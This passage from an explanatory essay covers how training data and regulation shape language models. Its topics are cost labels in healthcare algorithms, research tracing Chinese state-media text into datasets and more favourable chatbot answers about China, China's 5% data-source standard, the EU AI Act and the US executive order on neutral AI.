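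Researchers still use cost as a label and as a measure of success. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* proposes using Norwegian models of future spending to guide preventive care. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) judges a model partly by the share of a group's total cost that its highest-ranked patients account for, a common measure among organisations that pay for care.

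*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than an outcome it should not be predicting. The test could flag some bad labels before hospitals start using them. But someone has to name the unacceptable outcome first, and in the Optum case that would have required already suspecting that cost was a problem.

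Language models now help analysts build such algorithms. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code for selecting patients for care management, using synthetic records from Obermeyer's study. The records had another flaw as training data because some patients had already been in the programme. If extra care had lowered a patient's costs, a model trained on those costs could wrongly score similar patients as not needing help. One remedy is to train only on patients who had not enrolled.

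Without guidance, none of the 180 answers from the older language models addressed this problem, and only 3 of 150 from the newer ones did. When the request included an explanation of how enrolment affects costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, the newer models addressed it 99% of the time. Zhang and Coston had already fixed cost as the outcome, so they did not test whether a language model would suggest predicting illness instead. Such a suggestion could strongly influence analysts. Zhang and Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure their AI assistant favoured, although the researchers had assigned that preference at random.

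## Governments: controlled media in the data and rules on what data may be used

Like companies, researchers and website owners, governments shape training datasets. Some control what their country's press and websites may publish, and a few have begun to regulate the data developers use or the answers their models give.

Control of the press affects a dataset before any crawler runs. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a new railway, half of them critical. Censors delete 400 of the 500 critical posts, and 300 local news sites reprint an official article praising the railway. The web now holds 100 critical pages and 800 favourable ones, so if a crawler fetches every page, 11% of them will be critical. Removing the duplicate copies of the official article raises the share to 17%, still far below the original 50%. No filter setting will bring back the deleted posts. Dodge and colleagues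 rebuilt C4 without its blocklist, but outsiders cannot rebuild a dataset without the censorship, so its effect is much harder to measure.

### Official text in Chinese datasets

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of influence from datasets to chatbots' answers in six studies, five of them about China. They used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

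They searched for this text in CulturaX, an open dataset built from Common Crawl that has about 189 million Chinese documents. For each pair of documents, they counted the five-word sequences in each and calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts. They treated a similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

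About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was much higher, between 3.3% and 24%, among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, while documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a builder who blocked those domains would leave most of the copied text in the dataset.

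Most of the matching pages are not reprints. Many combine several items and share only a passage with an official article, which may be why CulturaX's deduplication did not remove them. The 1.64% is the share of pages that contain some official wording, and such wording probably makes up a smaller share of the text itself.

In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a dataset than Chinese-language Wikipedia. They counted text matching state-produced news anywhere on the web, but for Wikipedia they counted only pages from its own site, which are 0.04% of the Chinese documents, and so left out copies on other sites. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the news, a fairer comparison, the ratio fell to 12.

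OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models could reproduce the official text. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished it from other Chinese pages, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were also less predictable, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. The rates do not show how much official text the models were trained on, because the researchers deliberately chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

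### An experiment with added documents

Finding official text in the training data does not show that the text changes a model's answers. Only one of the six studies tested for that effect directly, by changing the training data and keeping everything else the same.

Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles that the government had scripted, another on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They then gave every version the same instruction-following training in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had no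 extra Chinese training, and picked whichever answer was more favourable to the Chinese government.

After the model was retrained on 6,400 scripted articles, GPT-4o picked its answer as the more favourable one nearly 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. If the retraining had had no effect, the figure would have been 50%. The researchers tested the model after every 6,400 documents, so this was their first measurement, and fewer articles might have been enough to change the answers. The unscripted state news and the ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

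The 80% measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. Some of the changes were large, though single answers are a poor guide to the averages. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is not an autocracy but a democratic country. The version trained on ordinary pages still answered that China is autocratic, but its answer to another question described local elections as fair and the electoral system as multi-party.

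This is good evidence that official text can cause a slant, and a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 gave similar results. It is much weaker evidence of how large the slant is in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the added articles last, and later documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. Its earlier training data also contained so little Chinese that it included few other accounts of Chinese politics in that language. When the researchers translated the instruction training data into Chinese, the articles had less effect, so a company's later training may remove some of the slant.

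The effect was strongest when the question was in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, less strongly, in Korean, which both share some written tokens with Chinese. English answers changed too, but by less. If commercial models had learned from official text in the same way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

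Waight and colleagues ran a preregistered test of that prediction. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, the same questions in both languages about political leaders and institutions. They then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and asked nine research assistants which answer was more favourable to its subject. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time when it was another country, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

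For other models, the researchers used a language model as the judge. It rated the answer to the Chinese-language question as the more favourable one 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. Within each company's range, the more capable model showed the larger difference. Several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English.

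Real users' questions gave the same result. The researchers took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and every model answered more favourably in Chinese. People also use chatbots to write about politics. In a sample of political requests in Chinese, half asked ChatGPT to produce text for schoolwork or a job, so some of the slant may end up on new web pages and in the next crawl.

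The last study looked beyond China to 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Finland, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's press supplies much of the text in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable to the government than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the languages, or the national-language answer was slightly more critical.

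The models tested in the journal article were out of date by the time it appeared, because peer review took nearly a year and a half. According to Good Authority, the researchers repeated the tests on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (since superseded), and found the same pattern.

### Other reasons why answers differ between languages

These comparisons show that a model's answers differ between languages, but they leave open several explanations besides state media.

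People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, regardless of censorship. The training experiment gives this some support, since ordinary Chinese pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to China. But censorship has also affected the ordinary pages, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from public opinion. The state news had a stronger effect than the ordinary pages, and the scripted news had the strongest, which is hard to explain by public opinion alone.

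The companies' later choices may matter as well. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects the training data, the languages the model supports and the moderation of its answers. These causes are hard to separate when outsiders cannot inspect the models. A chatbot may also infer where a user lives from the language of the question and give the answer that user is likely to prefer. This tendency would also come from training, but not necessarily from state media.

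There is some evidence against the explanation that the models are simply worse in the languages of countries without a free press, which tend to be poorer and have less text online. The 37 countries include Estonia and Iceland, which have small languages and free newspapers. Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the pattern, so the models were not just more polite about everybody in Vietnamese or Turkmen. The pattern held when they replaced English with Spanish as the comparison language, so hostile coverage in English is unlikely to be the main cause.

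Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. They seem to be right that an effect exists. Its size in commercial models is unknown, because no company has trained the same large model with and without the official text.

They found no sign that governments had set out to influence language models, though they expect some to try. The mechanism is not always harmful. In a smaller test on vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health authorities influence answers in much the same way, and few people would want a model to ignore those authorities. A model trained without state media would also know less about what the Chinese government says and does. There is therefore a stronger case for limiting how often official text is repeated, or for teaching models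 to name their source, than for removing the text.

In an interview reported in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Waight said people often talk as if AI learned from the internet "in some neutral way". A larger crawl would not make the training data neutral, because it would still lack the posts that censors delete.

### China's 5% rule

China also regulates training data directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that models pick up from society through their data from restrictions that a government orders companies to apply. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both English and Chinese. This is one indication of the difference, because Chinese web text alone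 would probably not produce an equally strong slant in English.

The main rules on data are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654—2025, means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the registration process for chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it.

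Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, the developer must check another sample and discard the source if the share is above 5%. An appendix to the standard lists 29 types of such information in four groups.

| Group | Types | What it covers |
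|---|---|---|
| Against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism; endangering national security or harming the national image; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and other kinds |
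| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Harm to health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation or honour; breaches of privacy or of rights over personal information; other violations |

Much of this would be uncontroversial in other countries, where developers also remove pornography and hate speech from their data. "Harming the national image" is more contentious because it could cover an accurate report on a collapsed school, and the appendix makes no exception for accuracy. How checkers label such a report depends on what they think the national image is, so two careful checkers could give the same newspaper very different scores.

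Suppose two news sites have 100,000 articles each, and the checkers would flag 4% of the articles on the first site and 6% on the second. The standard also requires developers to filter everything they keep, so they must remove the flagged articles from the first site. The table assumes that the filter makes no mistakes.

| | Site with 4% flagged | Site with 6% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged articles | 4,000 | 6,000 |
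| Acceptable articles lost | 0 | 94,000 |
| Articles left for training | 96,000 | 0 |

The two sites differ by 2,000 flagged articles, but the dataset includes 96,000 more articles from the first than from the second. If the flagged articles are investigations of officials, the dataset also loses the second site's football reports and recipes. Editors who want their site to stay in Chinese training datasets therefore have a reason to keep such reporting below 5% of its articles.

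Chance also affects which sites pass, because the standard does not set a sample size for each source. With a sample of 100 articles, the 4% site has about a 21% chance of failing a single check, and the 6% site has a 44% chance of passing one. If the checks before and after collection are independent, 62% of sites like the first would pass both, as would 19% of sites like the second. A sample of 4,000 articles would almost always give the right result.

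The definition of a source leaves another gap, because a source can be either a single domain or a whole open dataset. If a dataset combines 100 sites of equal size, 99 with 1% of their content flagged and one with 6%, then 1.05% of the dataset is flagged. A developer who crawls the 6% site directly has to reject it, but one who downloads the dataset may keep the site and filter out the flagged pages.

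### Filters, foreign data and enforcement

The filtering rules are more detailed than the 5% rule. The Standardization Administration of China recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, while the list that Google used for C4 had about 400. After filtering, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 or more items must be free of the listed content. In a larger sample that the developer checks with keywords or classifiers, at least 98% must be free of it. As with C4's blocklist, keywords can remove too much. A list that contains the names of banned movements will remove historians' accounts of those movements as well as the movements' own pamphlets.

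Developers who use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must ensure that it is "reasonably combined" with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio, but under its test procedure a developer who uses no foreign data passes automatically, while one who uses some has to show that the proportion is reasonable. Another clause calls for several sources in each language, but this doesn't guarantee diversity, because several newspapers that print the same scripted article would satisfy it.

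The standard also applies to outputs. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the listed content and of serious errors. The model must refuse questions that are plainly meant to draw out banned material. It must also answer a set of at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot comply by making its chatbot refuse all political questions, and the answers the chatbot gives must also meet the standard.

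Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly companies follow these rules. In a note to its English translation of the standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese AI companies. To check compliance with the 5% rule, assessors read at least a tenth of the developer's own records of its checks. Some other clauses look nearly impossible to follow for a web-sized dataset, such as the one requiring consent from people whose personal information is in the data. The clause on obeying robots.txt is much easier to follow.

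DeepSeek-R1 appeared ten months before the standard took effect, so comparing it with GPT-4o cannot measure the standard's effect. The standard developed from technical guidance the same committee issued in February 2024. Earlier rules, the Chinese web and the company's own later training could each have contributed to DeepSeek's answers.

### European and American rules

The European Union and the United States also have rules that affect training data. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, applies to language models that federal agencies buy.

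| Rule | What it asks for | What it governs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | Little "illegal and unhealthy" content, and a reasonable share of domestic data | Data and outputs | In effect since November 2025 |
| EU Act, high-risk systems | Data that represent the people on whom the system will be used | Data | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Act, general-purpose models | A public summary of the training data | Disclosure of data | Applies since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
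| US order | Truthful answers with no deliberate ideological slant | Outputs | A condition in federal contracts |

The European rule for high-risk systems comes closest to what a statistician would ask for. As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it requires datasets to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors as possible "in view of the intended purpose". Developers must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect people's health or rights. The intended purpose determines, at least on paper, which population a dataset should match, so a hiring tool for use in Portugal needs data that resemble Portuguese applicants. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a developer to over-sample a minority where that makes the tool more accurate, as in the example based on the formula from Rolf and colleagues.

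The rule also covers labels, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator might have used it to object to the cost label in Optum's hospital algorithm, but only if the developer had declared that the algorithm's purpose was to find the patients who most need care, not to forecast spending. The duty to look for biases that affect health would give a regulator a second reason to object.

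The high-risk rules are not yet binding. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one standard, on quality management. "Sufficiently representative" therefore still has no agreed technical meaning.

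The same amendment makes it easier to check how a system treats different groups. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission, where strictly necessary, to other AI systems and models and to organisations that use high-risk systems.

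A separate proposal would loosen privacy law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. The proposal is not yet law.

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so there is no population for their data to represent, and the Act does not require the data to represent one. Developers must instead publish a summary of their training content and keep a fuller account for regulators, including how they filtered the data. The European Commission's template for the summary requires the names of large public datasets and a list of the domains that supplied the most text. This should help outsiders see, for instance, whether a model's news comes mainly from outlets that allow crawlers, but it will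 not show them which pages a quality classifier removed.

### What would count as a neutral answer

The American order sets two conditions for the models that agencies buy, but does not address which data a developer may use. The models' answers to factual questions must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Developers also must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these conditions into their contracts. Companies can meet part of the second condition by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

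The order has a reasonable motive. In 2024 Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after users published historically inaccurate ones, and a government can fairly refuse to pay for software that alters history to suit a cause. The rule also covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of ideological dogma, which is a political judgement about which views count as ideology. A later president could keep the wording about neutrality and give a different example.

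Rules on outputs are easier to check than rules on data, because anyone with access to a model can test its answers, while only the developer can inspect a private dataset. However, the neutrality condition covers only a developer's deliberate slants. If Waight and colleagues are right, nobody at OpenAI chose the difference between GPT-4o's answers in Chinese and in English, so the condition probably doesn't cover it. An agency that tested the model only in English would also miss it.

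The other rules would not work much better in this case. A summary of domains under the European Act would reveal few of the pages with official text, because only 12% of those pages come from known government or news domains. The Chinese standard was not written to limit official text, and its rules on foreign data and the national image could increase the share of such text in training data.

An agency that did test in both languages would still need a standard to compare the answers against. One version of Llama 2 answered that China is an autocracy and another that it is a democracy. The midpoint would be "a hybrid", which is how the version that researchers trained on unscripted news from the state-controlled press described China's system. The order's condition on truthfulness is more useful here than its condition on neutrality, because a tester applying it would look at evidence about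 how China is governed instead of taking the midpoint between two answers. It works only for questions that evidence can settle. For a question such as whether Xi is a good leader, the tester would have to decide which values to judge him by.
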